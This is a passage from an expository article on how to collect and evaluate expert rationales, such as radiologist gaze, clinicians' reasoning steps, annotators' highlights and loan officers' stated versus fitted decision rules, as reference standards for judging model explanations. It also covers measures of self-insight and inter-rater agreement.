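Before the correction, an outline that ignored the patient's illness did as well as a trained radiologist. Afterwards, Grad-CAM matched the radiologist, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be as similar to radiologists' gaze as other radiologists' gaze is. But both similarities were small. The human ceiling, the score experts obtain against one another, was only 0.028 on a scale from −2 to 2, so the radiologists' gaze had very little in common once the correction removed their shared habits. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is chance, the radiologists still scored higher than Grad-CAM, 0.558 to 0.529.

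The best Grad-CAM map also didn't explain any single output, because it was an average over all 14 labels, including those the network considered absent. Averaging over all the labels probably helped because radiologists check for every abnormality, including the ones they don't find. This also makes gaze a poor record of their reasons. A radiologist who checks the heart and finds it normal may leave the same trace as one who finds it enlarged.

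### Weights for the columns of a table

For *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure* (2025), Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi worked with a company that builds machines for making tissue paper. They trained a neural network on more than 650 records to predict whether the paper's bulk and resistance would be low, medium or high. Production experts and data analysts then agreed how important each input should be, also as low, medium or high, for 15 inputs for bulk and 17 for resistance. They rated product type and number of layers high for both, and the strength of the raw paper low for bulk and medium for resistance.

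The researchers used these levels to compare two attribution methods. SHAP assigns each input its average contribution across all possible subsets of the inputs. BoCSoR, their own method, takes cases close to the network's decision boundary and counts how often changing one input alone reverses the decision. Each method ranked the inputs. If the experts had rated three inputs high, the top three in the ranking counted as high, and the lower levels were assigned the same way. The score was the share of inputs whose level matched the experts' rating, and a random ranking would score about 36% for bulk and 38% for resistance.

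BoCSoR matched the experts' ratings more closely than SHAP in most comparisons, although SHAP did better for one of the three bulk levels. Alfeo and colleagues wanted a way to tell whether a method overestimates or underestimates an input's importance. This comparison can't show that, because the experts rated what matters in papermaking. The network got about 18% of the bulk levels and 30% of the resistance levels wrong, so it may well have relied on other things.

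These ratings also apply to the whole task, so to give reasons for individual cases, the experts would have to weight the inputs again for each batch of paper. A single weight can't show that one input's importance depends on another. If thickness mattered only for paper with several layers, an expert would still have to give it one number.

### Free text

Free text lets an expert mention a missing test, a combination of facts or something learned from an earlier case, but the texts are hard to compare afterwards. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) showed people clips of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to storage spots. The participants predicted where the player was heading and answered questions about why they did or didn't find particular goals likely. In a second study, experts explained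 behaviour in the strategy game StarCraft.

The researchers sorted 864 explanations from the two games into 11 concepts, then built a program that answers the same questions. Its explanations matched people's in over 73% of the Sokoban scenarios tested. Asking "why not" is useful in any domain, because people who are asked only why they chose an answer may not mention what ruled out the alternatives.

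### Reasoning steps in medicine

Language models often explain a diagnosis in steps, so several groups have asked physicians to write steps for comparison. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a set of 500 difficult medical questions, and ten medical experts agreed on the reasoning steps for each.

One question concerns a stroke patient who develops a fever and a cough after a week in hospital. The experts' reasoning has three steps:

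1. The fever and the blood counts suggest a bacterial infection.
2. New pneumonia after a week in hospital was probably acquired there.
3. In early cases without a ventilator, the most common cause is *Staphylococcus aureus*.

The language model Llama-3.3-70B gave roughly the first two steps but chose a different bacterium, so its explanation scored two out of three. The experts' record also has a flaw, because the white cell count they cite in step 1 is within the normal range. Llama called the count "slightly elevated" and apparently still got credit for the step.

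Marking such explanations by hand is slow, so Zhou and colleagues had another language model do it. When the model had the experts' steps, its scores correlated with human experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87. Without the steps, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.27, which is strong evidence that the steps are worth collecting. Standard measures of text similarity did little better, at −0.17 to 0.45. The choice of judging model still matters, because three small models gave the same explanations much higher marks than the larger ones did.

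A score that counts covered steps can favour long explanations. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a medical language model covered 62.8% of the clinicians' reference steps, and GPT-5.0 covered 50.8%. Two physicians then compared the models' explanations of cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred the medical model's explanations for completeness 36 times to 3, but for conciseness only 17 times to 16.

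Physicians usually learn about a patient gradually, and a list of steps written after all the facts are known doesn't show how their opinion changed. In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 1,238 exam questions into 3,078 stages, from the patient's own account through the examination to laboratory and imaging results. Each stage lists the new findings, the disorders suspected so far and the reason for suspecting them. If a finding changes nothing, the record contains a set phrase to that effect.

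Models wrote the first drafts of these records. Physicians heavily revised nearly all of the 680 drafts from a small Llama model. The other 558 drafts came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and the reviewers left 57.1% of them unchanged. They may have been right, but a score against those records partly measures how closely an explanation resembles DeepSeek-R1's output.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a template that can record evidence against a diagnosis. Emergency physicians worked through 194 test cases drawn from real patients, each with three to five possible diagnoses. After each finding, they rated how it changed the likelihood of every diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For example, a normal blood test for heart damage might get −2 for a heart attack, +1 for acid reflux and 0 for a broken rib. Two physicians gave exactly the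 same rating only 52.6% of the time, and a third settled their disagreements.

A language model answers the same questions, and its score depends on whether its ratings change in the same direction as the physicians' and by a similar amount. This checks the model's judgements at each stage rather than the wording of an explanation. The ratings can also reflect interactions between findings, because physicians judge each finding in light of the earlier ones. But the whole effect of a combination is then attributed to the finding that came last, so a different order could produce different ratings.

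Physicians don't always reason in steps. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, wrote reference reasoning for 180 short cases and classified each by its main type of reasoning. The largest group, with 57 cases, was case recognition, in which a physician knows the diagnosis because the patient resembles earlier patients. Physicians wrote out reasoning for these cases too. That reasoning presumably justifies the diagnosis well, but it can't closely describe how somebody recognised it.

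### How the instructions change the record

Sen and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard instruction for collecting rationales. Some ask annotators for enough evidence to justify the decision, while others ask for all the evidence, and the exact wording of the instructions is often unknown. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked the seven datasets in ERASER, a widely used collection, and found that none properly described both the annotators and their instructions.

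Suppose a film review complains about a dull plot, wooden acting and terrible dialogue. An annotator who has to mark just enough evidence to show that the review is negative might mark only the dialogue. A model that relied on the plot would then get no credit, although its explanation would have counted as correct if the annotator had marked all the evidence.

Asking people to mark all their reasons may not produce a complete record. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, ran experiments in which 332 people labelled ten film reviews and marked their reasons. One instruction asked for the most important words and phrases, and another asked for "ALL" of them. Across six instructions, the median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, and the differences weren't significant. The analysis included 18 people per instruction, so it could have missed a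 modest effect.

How people selected text had a clearer effect than the wording. In a later round, people who could drag across a phrase marked 14.2% of the words, while those who had to click on each word marked 5.7%. The first group tended to select whole phrases such as "worst movie I have seen", and the second only "worst movie".

Chiang and Lee had more success with a concrete test of importance, telling crowd workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. On film reviews, the workers marked 21% of the words, compared with 29% to 38% under vaguer instructions, and agreed with one another more. The test closely resembles the deletion formula behind many feature attributions, which makes the workers' marks easier to compare with those attributions. But it works badly when a text repeats its evidence. One of the reviews contains both "one of the best films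 of the year" and "masterpiece". Removing just one leaves the verdict clear, so a careful worker might mark neither.

The instruction given to workers also changed which explanation method scored better. Chiang and Lee compared plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Plain gradients scored higher, 0.42 to 0.35, when workers had marked the parts "critical for predicting" the sentiment. Integrated Gradients scored higher, 0.47 to 0.42, when workers had used the removal test. The model was the same in both comparisons, but the gaps are uncertain because the scores come from only 100 reviews.

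Most annotators can only mark a word or leave it unmarked. Sen and colleagues use the sentence "He's not too bad" to show why this is a problem. If an annotator highlights "not", "too" and "bad", a machine explanation that picks "not" and "bad" overlaps with the highlights exactly as much as one that picks "too" and "bad", even though "too bad" reverses the meaning. Graded marks can fix this, but their meaning depends on where the grades come from. In Mohseni and colleagues' maps, 0.3 means that three people out of ten circled an area, not that the area had a weight of 0.3 in anybody's decision. Researchers who want that weight have to ask each annotator for it.

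Annotators often don't make the decision that they explain. According to *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), researchers typically give them the correct label and ask for reasons to support it. A loan officer who would have approved a loan then has to give reasons for refusing it if the correct label is a refusal. Taking away the choice of label seems to make the recorded reasons more consistent. In *ER-Test* (2022), different workers' highlights overlapped at a rate of 0.78 when they only had to highlight, and 0.66 when they also had to choose the label. The lower figure may better reflect how much the workers' actual reasons agree.

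If annotators choose the label, the study's designers must decide whether to ask for it before or after the reasons. Sullivan and colleagues asked for the label first, so the reasons may be justifications made after the fact. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators highlighted the evidence before they judged a claim. This order may make them study the evidence more closely than they normally would, and so change their decision. Asking for the decision first seems better for recording how experts normally decide.

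Annotators also need a way to report that nothing stood out. Chiang and Lee rejected every response without a marked word, and Sullivan and colleagues made people select at least one. Nobody can tell a forced mark from a real one afterwards. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* describes a better arrangement, in which people could call a text neutral instead of having to find reasons for a sentiment they didn't see. Most forms also have no place to record evidence against the annotator's answer. When Sullivan and colleagues asked for it, the median participant marked a further 3.5% to 4.8% of the words.

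### A sample form

Every extra question takes time. Sullivan and colleagues found that labelling and marking reasons took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. Kutlu and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, collected 10,000 judgements of web pages and found that experienced workers needed almost no extra time to give rationales. Neither result is a good guide to how long professionals would need for a detailed form, so a bank might use the full version on only a sample of files.

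The form below is for the loan applicant from the first section, who has missed two payments. The officer sees the file but not the model's output.

| Field | Sample answer | Why the form includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Your decision (you can't change it later) | Refuse | The reasons then belong to a decision the officer really made |
| 2. Your confidence, from 1 to 6 | 4 | Disagreement with a model means less on a close call |
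| 3. How far did each fact move you, from −2 (towards lending) to +2 (towards refusing)? Use 0 for no effect | Missed payments +2, debt +1, income 0, years at address −1, postcode 0 | Covers all the evidence, including evidence for lending, and suits comparison with a feature attribution |
| 4. Which facts would have been enough by themselves? | Missed payments and debt together | Keeps "enough" separate from "all" |
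| 5. Did any single fact decide the case? | No | The officer doesn't have to invent a main reason |
| 6. Did any fact matter only because of another? | Debt, because of the missed payments | Separate weights can't show a combination |
| 7. Was anything missing from the file? | Any explanation for the missed payments | Nobody can mark absent evidence |
| 8. What else do you know that made these facts matter? | People who have just fallen behind often fall further behind | Records background knowledge |
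| 9. What is the smallest change that would have led you to lend? | One missed payment instead of two | Suits comparison with a counterfactual explanation |

The bank should store the form's exact wording and layout alongside the officers' answers, so that anyone who later scores a model against those answers knows what the officers had to do.

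## Checking stated rules against actual decisions

A loan officer can honestly describe how they make decisions and still be wrong. To check the description, researchers have to compare it with a series of decisions the officer has made. This comparison tests self-insight, which is how well the rule people say they use matches the rule their decisions show.

### Why sincere people misreport

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case against trusting people's accounts of their own minds. They reviewed experiments in which researchers had changed people's behaviour and also asked them about it. In one, volunteers took painful electric shocks during a learning task, and the experimenters then asked them to repeat it. They gave some volunteers a good reason, that the research was important, but told others only that the experimenter was curious. The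 second group then learned faster and showed weaker skin responses, as if the shocks now hurt less. The usual explanation is that they had justified their choice by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad, but they didn't report significantly less pain than the first group.

In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards the position they had argued for. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that they had changed their minds.

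Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by applying a theory about what usually causes such behaviour, rather than by observing their own thinking. The explanation will be right if the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A loan officer would therefore name missed payments whether or not they had affected the decision, and wouldn't think to name an untidy application form even if it had. Even a correct answer would be poor evidence of introspection, because a colleague could have guessed it.

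These two experiments differ from professional judgement because they tested whether people noticed a change in their feelings or opinions, not whether they could name the facts they had weighed. Many studies like the one with shocks also rely on finding no significant difference in what people reported, which could result from crude questions. But Nisbett and Wilson also cover studies that asked people what had influenced them, and their answers were no more accurate than those of outside observers.

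*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that the accuracy of a verbal report depends on what people are asked to report and when. Thinking aloud is fairly reliable because people report information while they are attending to it. Later reports depend on memory, and people have to infer an answer if asked about something they never attended to, as is often the case with motives and reasons. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" are especially risky after a long series of cases, because people have forgotten the details and their practised steps have become automatic. Ericsson and Simon trust specific reports more. Someone who claims to have used subgoals to solve a problem may be guessing, but it is harder to explain away a subgoal that the person can name and that fits the other evidence.

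The two papers disagree less than is usually thought. Both give reasons to doubt people's generalisations about what caused many past decisions, and a stated decision rule is such a generalisation. Ericsson and Simon's defence applies mainly to reports of what people were attending to during one decision. Even an accurate report of attention may not show what influenced the choice, because a doctor can read a test result carefully without it affecting the decision.

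### Inferring a rule from decisions

Policy capturing, also called judgement analysis, infers a person's rule from their decisions without asking for reasons. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, used it to study British family doctors. One of the studies, with 36 doctors, went as follows:

1. **Design the cases.** Harries made up 100 patients described by 12 cues, such as cholesterol level, smoking, weight and attitude to treatment. The cues varied almost independently of one another.
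2. **Collect the judgements.** For each patient, the doctors marked how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug, on a scale from "very low" to "very high".
3. **Repeat some cases.** The first 30 patients came round again at the end. If a doctor treats the same patient differently the second time, no fixed rule can reproduce both answers, so the repeats show how good a fit to expect.
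4. **Fit a regression for each doctor.** It finds the weights b that best reproduce that doctor's judgements from the cues X:

   predicted judgement = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b₁₂X₁₂

5. **Compare the fitted weights with the stated ones.** After the last case, the doctors rated from 0 to 10 how much bearing each cue had had on their decisions.

The cues come in different units, so researchers first convert the weights to a common scale. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish family doctors and back pain, divides each standardised regression weight by the sum of them all. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, starts instead from the correlation r between each cue and the judgements:

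relative weight of cue i = |rᵢ| / (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_K|)

where K is the number of cues. The two methods agree when the cues are unrelated to one another, but they can differ a lot when the cues overlap.

Doctors may judge invented patients differently from real ones. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes a test in which rheumatologists judged patients in the clinic and then, some weeks later, from written descriptions. The two sets of judgements typically had a correlation of 0.9. Agreement was weaker in a similar study of ear infections, where much of the evidence is visual.

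### The lens model

Policy capturing describes the expert, whether or not the expert is right. Adding the true outcomes allows researchers to check both. The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgement as a lens, with the true state of affairs on one side, the judgement on the other and the cues in between. Researchers fit one regression that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judgement from the same cues. The lens model equation then breaks down the expert's accuracy:

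r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

| Symbol | Definition | Meaning for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Correlation between judgements and outcomes | How accurate the officer is |
| R_e | Correlation between outcomes and the first regression's predictions | How well the facts in the file predict default |
| R_s | Correlation between judgements and the second regression's predictions | How closely the officer follows a fixed linear rule |
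| G | Correlation between the two regressions' predictions | How similar the officer's rule is to the best linear rule |
| C | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | Whether the officer picks up something real that both regressions miss |

Suppose R_e is 0.8, R_s is 0.85 and G is 0.9. If C is 0, the officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.61. If C is 0.3, perhaps because the officer notices an informative combination of facts, the second term adds 0.09 and accuracy rises to 0.71.

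Low accuracy can have several causes, and some aren't the expert's fault. Harries cites a study in which physicians' estimates of pneumonia differed in accuracy between Illinois, Nebraska and Virginia. The available information predicted pneumonia less well in Illinois, so even a physician who used it perfectly would have been less accurate there.

The two regressions also describe two of the things an explanation might have to match, with the judgement regression describing the expert's behaviour and the outcome regression describing what matters in the domain. These can differ greatly. Kirwan and colleagues describe a study of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) in which doctors gave heart rate the least weight of all the cues, although it was the most important one for predicting the diagnosis.

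### A worked example with three cues

An invented loan officer reads eight files that cover every combination of three facts, and estimates each applicant's risk of default.

| File | Two missed payments? | High debt? | Recent move? | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 10% |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | 14% |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 20% |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | 70% |
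| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 70% |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | 80% |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 84% |

In a balanced set like this, each regression weight is the difference between two averages. The four applicants with missed payments average 76% and the other four 16%, so the weight for missed payments is 60 points. The same calculation gives 10 points for high debt (51% against 41%) and 2 for a recent move (47% against 45%). The officer then divides 100 points among the three facts.

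| Cue | Stated weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 50 | 83 |
| High debt | 30 | 14 |
| Recent move | 20 | 3 |

The officer ranks the cues correctly but greatly overstates the weights of the minor ones. The stated and fitted weights still correlate at 0.98, because a correlation doesn't depend on how spread out the weights are. Many studies of self-insight report such correlations, so a high correlation can leave this kind of error undetected.

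Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to recover a rule, one by statistics and one by asking the person who uses it. Either attempt can fail, so a mismatch can also appear when the officer has described the rule correctly.

Regression can misestimate the weight an officer gives each cue when the cues usually occur together. Suppose the bank uses 20 real files, in which ten applicants have both missed payments and high debt, nine have neither, and one has missed payments only. A second officer starts from 10% and really does add 30 points for each fact. The file with only missed payments should get 40%, but the officer slips and writes 60%. The regression now gives missed payments 50 points and debt only 10, because that one file determines how the 60 points are divided between them. In a balanced set, with five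 files for each combination, the same slip would give 32 and 28.

Using correlations instead of regression weights doesn't solve the problem. On the 20 real files, the nurses' formula gives missed payments 52% and debt 48%. That split looks right, but the formula would give almost the same one for an officer who ignored debt altogether.

A non-linear rule causes a different failure. Suppose a third officer puts the risk at 90% if an applicant has both missed payments and high debt, and at 10% otherwise. This officer can fairly say that the two facts matter equally, since neither counts without the other. If only four of 20 applicants have missed payments, and high debt affects half of those four and half of the other 16, the regression gives missed payments 40 points and debt 16. Adding a term for the combination would recover the rule exactly, but only if the researcher thinks to include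 it.

### Evidence that experts lack self-insight

Rheumatologists described their own rules poorly in a study that Harries summarises, in which 89 of them judged disease activity from ten clinical measures. Rules fitted to their judgements explained 73% of the variance in those judgements, while the rules the doctors stated explained 39%. Giving every measure equal weight explained 41%. For 49 of the 89 doctors, equal weights predicted their judgements better than the weights they had stated.

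The regressions outperformed the doctors' stated rules even on cases they weren't fitted to. In a smaller comparison, with four doctors who described detailed rules in interviews, Kirwan and colleagues report that the regressions explained 88% of the variance on new patients, while the interview rules explained 34%.

Stated rules can also hide disagreement between experts. Kirwan and colleagues describe two doctors who diagnosed ear infections from the look of the eardrum. Each doctor's stated rule matched that doctor's own diagnoses nearly as well as the rule fitted to them. The two doctors would agree on 80% of cases according to their stated rules, but on only 58% according to their fitted rules. Harries found the same tendency among family doctors judging the risk of heart disease. Agreement between the doctors was 0.82 for their stated rules and 0.62 for their fitted rules, where 1 is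 complete agreement. The doctors had presumably learned much the same textbook account of what matters, and repeated it when asked.

The family doctors had 12 or 13 cues available, but on average only four or five had a significant effect on their judgements, and never more than eight. Cues that doctors called unimportant had no significant effect, but only some of those they called important did. Doctors' reports were therefore more reliable when they called a cue unimportant than when they called it important. Some of the apparent overstatement of cues' importance could be a statistical artefact, since 100 cases may be too few to detect a small influence.

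Harries also checked whether non-linear rules had created a false mismatch. Allowing for non-linear effects, such as an interaction between age and sex, improved the fit for 21 of 36 doctors in the prescribing task, but those 21 did not have significantly worse self-insight than the other 15. Non-linearity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the mismatch, although Harries could test only the forms that the doctors had mentioned or that seemed likely.

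*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) offers a better explanation. In the study, 30 doctors chose which facts to uncover before deciding whether to prescribe. The importance they gave each fact resembled how often they looked at it, but not how much it affected their decisions. This fits Ericsson and Simon's account, in which people know what they attended to. Stated weights may therefore share a flaw with eye-tracking records, since both can show what an expert checked rather than what affected the decision.

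### Can people recognise their own rules?

People may know their own rules but be unable to express them as numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested this with students who had judged 100 possible roommates. As Harries recounts, the students saw the fitted rules of everyone in the group and picked out their own far more often than chance. Their 1989 study found a similar result with job offers.

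Harries, Evans and Dennis repeated the test with 32 family doctors, about ten months after the doctors had made their decisions. Each doctor saw 12 rules drawn as bar charts and had three guesses, so the chance of success by luck was 25%. Harries gives the results for the two main tasks, with 30 doctors in each:

| Rule to recognise | Cholesterol drugs | Migraine prevention |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's fitted rule | 17 (57%) | 12 (40%) |
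| The doctor's stated rule | 18 (60%) | 12 (40%) |

All four results are better than chance, so the doctors knew something about how they decided. But they recognised the rules they had stated no better than the rules the researchers had calculated. Forgetting probably explains some of the failures.

Success is also hard to interpret because it depends on who else is in the set. A doctor who knows only that they care more about the patient's attitude than most doctors do could find the right chart without knowing any of the other weights. The roommate study had the same problem, since students recognised their rules best in the version where their judgements differed most from one another, not the one where their stated and fitted weights matched best.

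### Newer evidence of accurate introspection

The strongest evidence for self-insight comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies had 1,144 participants in total. In the first three, members of the American public made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

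Participants also reported whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, treating all the relevant attributes as equally important, or noting only which option was better on each attribute. The researchers fitted models that allowed for these shortcuts and found that only 40% of participants had used the full weighted sum, which earlier studies of this kind had assumed everyone used.

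| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported all their shortcuts correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

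On a scale from −1 to 1, the stated weights for homes differed from the fitted ones by only 0.12 to 0.13 on average, so the correlations for homes don't just mask overstated minor cues. The average difference for films was 0.21. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

The remaining two studies tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim that an outsider could explain people's choices as well as the people themselves can. Observers saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. Morris and colleagues accept that the choosers may have relied on general knowledge of their own tastes rather than on introspection, but either way the choosers knew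 something that their choices didn't reveal to others.

Applying these figures to doctors would be a mistake. The participants were choosing what they liked, and nobody had taught them what should matter in a film. They saw the attributes in a table and were instructed at the start to pay attention to how they chose. About half the participants in the homes studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to remember.

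The number of cues probably matters too. In a 1975 study by Cook and Stewart, summarized by Harries, faculty members and graduate students assessed applicants. With three cues, stated weights explained 72% to 76% of the variance and fitted weights explained 79% to 83%. With seven cues, stated weights explained 49% to 58% and fitted weights 67% to 76%. Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of asking for the weights, and none closed the gap.

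The timing of the question may matter more than its format. In Reilly and Doherty's job study, stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.20 when students gave their weights before judging the jobs, and at 0.44 when they gave them afterwards. A bank should therefore ask its officers about their rule right after a set of decisions. It would have to test each officer to find those with good self-insight, because Morris and colleagues found that questionnaires about introspection didn't predict accuracy.

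### Choosing between stated and fitted rules

A stated rule is best treated as a norm that the expert endorses. It is useful for judging whether a model's reasons are acceptable, such as whether a bank would be willing to defend them to a customer. Loan officers' mistakes about how they actually decide matter less here, because the bank is asking how they think loans should be decided. For the same reason, the bank shouldn't present the stated rule as a record of how they decide.

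A fitted rule describes behaviour, so it is better than a stated rule for predicting an expert's decisions or finding influences the expert wouldn't mention. For example, four of Harries's doctors were more inclined to prescribe migraine prevention for men, which is hard to justify medically. If a model trained on their decisions learned the same habit, an accurate explanation would have to mention the patient's sex. The fitted rule would confirm that the habit came from the doctors, but nobody should use it as a standard of good reasons.

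Fitted rules can also help experts agree on a standard. Kirwan and colleagues describe two clinicians choosing patients for a trial, whose judgements correlated at 0.63. An hour discussing their decisions raised the correlation only to 0.64. It rose to 0.76 after they had seen and discussed each other's fitted rules.

A fitted rule holds only for the kinds of cases it was fitted to. If every applicant in the set has a similar income, income will get almost no weight, even if the officer would refuse anyone without a job. The rule also can't include a cue that the designers left out of the cases.

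A good fit also doesn't show how the expert thinks. Kirwan and colleagues describe regression models as showing that a doctor thinks "as if" combining the cues in a certain way. If the bank refuses anyone whose risk the first loan officer estimated at above 25%, it refuses files 5 to 8 and accepts the other four. A weighted sum of all three facts reproduces those decisions, but so does the single question "Has this applicant missed two payments?" An officer who remembers similar borrowers might also decide the same way. To tell these methods apart, the bank would need files on which they lead to different decisions, such as one for an applicant with a clean payment record and enormous debts. It would also help to have the officer think aloud while reading them.

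## Inconsistency within and between experts

Even a well-tested rule describes only one expert, and a reference standard usually draws on several. Experts can be inconsistent in three ways. An officer may refuse an applicant in March and accept the same file in November. Two officers may reach different decisions on the same file, or both may refuse the applicant, one because of the missed payments and the other because of the debt.

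### The same expert on a repeated case

A test-retest study checks an expert's consistency directly. Experts judge the same cases twice, with a gap that must be long enough for them to forget the cases, and researchers count how often the answers match. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, pathologists each read a set of 48 skin samples twice, at least eight months apart.

Experts can change their reasons as well as their decisions between readings of the same case. Fingerprint examiners mark minutiae, such as points where a ridge ends or splits, before they decide whether two prints come from the same finger. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) had 170 examiners mark 22 pairs of prints each. Examiners saw a few of the prints twice, and their marks varied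 substantially between the two occasions.

The researchers also measured what explained the variation in how many matching minutiae examiners marked. Differences between the prints explained 65% of it, and some examiners' habit of marking more than others explained 11%. The remaining 24% includes examiners' inconsistency with themselves, so it is roughly an upper limit on that inconsistency. This remainder corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.2 minutiae, which is large given that examiners typically switch from "inconclusive" to "same finger" somewhere between six and nine.

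Experience may not reduce inconsistency much. *Accuracy and reliability of feature selection by Chinese fingerprint examiners* also found significant variation within experts, and the average number of marks didn't differ significantly between examiners with low, moderate and high experience.

When experts haven't rated the same cases twice, researchers sometimes estimate each expert's consistency by training a model on that expert's ratings and checking how well it reproduces them. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, did this for 11 intensive-care consultants who had each rated 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. A low score doesn't prove that a consultant was inconsistent, because consistent ratings that follow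 a complicated rule are also hard to reproduce.

Repeatability alone is also too easy to achieve, since an officer who gives every applicant a 40% risk will never contradict themselves. *Empirical assessment of expertise* therefore proposes the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which rewards experts for telling cases apart and penalises them for treating the same case differently:

CWS = variation between different cases / variation between repeats of the same case

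Both quantities are usually mean squares, a standard measure of variation. In this invented example, two officers each estimate three applicants' risk of default twice.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 10%, then 14% | 36%, then 40% |
| Applicant 2 | 38%, then 42% | 38%, then 42% |
| Applicant 3 | 66%, then 70% | 40%, then 44% |
| Mean square between applicants | 1,568 | 8 |
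| Mean square between repeats | 8 | 8 |
| CWS | 196 | 1 |

The officers' judgments are equally repeatable, but B barely distinguishes one applicant from another. A bank could calculate the same index for the officers' reasons, using the ratings from −2 to +2 that they give each fact on the sample form. The files would have to really differ on the fact being rated, or even a good officer would score badly.

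An expert can have a high CWS and still be wrong. An officer who estimated risk from the first letter of the applicant's surname would score extremely well. Ulery and colleagues recorded one false match, by an examiner who had marked 14 corresponding minutiae on prints from different fingers. Examiners who marked 14 on prints from the same finger usually identified them as a match too, so the count would not have revealed the error.

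### Measuring agreement between experts

Suppose two loan officers highlight their reasons for a refusal in a ten-word note: "Missed two payments last year, owes much, recently changed jobs."

| | Missed | two | payments | last | year | owes | much | recently | changed | jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Officer B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |

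They treat six of the ten words alike, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.6, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each officer marked half the words. If they had chosen at random, both would have marked a given word with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both would have skipped it with the same probability, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.20. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

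Kappa can mislead when applied to highlights. If the note had another 90 words that neither officer marked, p_o would be 0.96, p_e would be 0.905 and kappa would rise to 0.58, although the officers would disagree about the reasons exactly as before. Kappas from short and long texts therefore aren't comparable. A simpler measure is the number of words both officers marked divided by the number either marked, which is 3/7 = 0.43 in both cases.

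Kappa also falls when nearly every case gets the same answer. *Towards a New Standard* reports 146 paired evaluations by two pathologists during a study of breast surgery. The pathologists agreed 98.6% of the time on whether the specimen was suitable, with a kappa of 0.651, and 97.3% of the time on whether it contained a tumour, with a kappa of 0.942. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement on suitability but only about 53% on tumours.

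Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the ten-word note, D_o is 0.40 and D_e is 0.53, so alpha is 0.24. It comes out slightly above kappa because it includes a correction for small samples. Alpha is often the better choice for rationales because it allows any number of annotators, missing answers and graded marks. Fleiss' kappa, another common measure, extends chance correction to more than two people but doesn't handle graded marks.

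### Experts who decide differently

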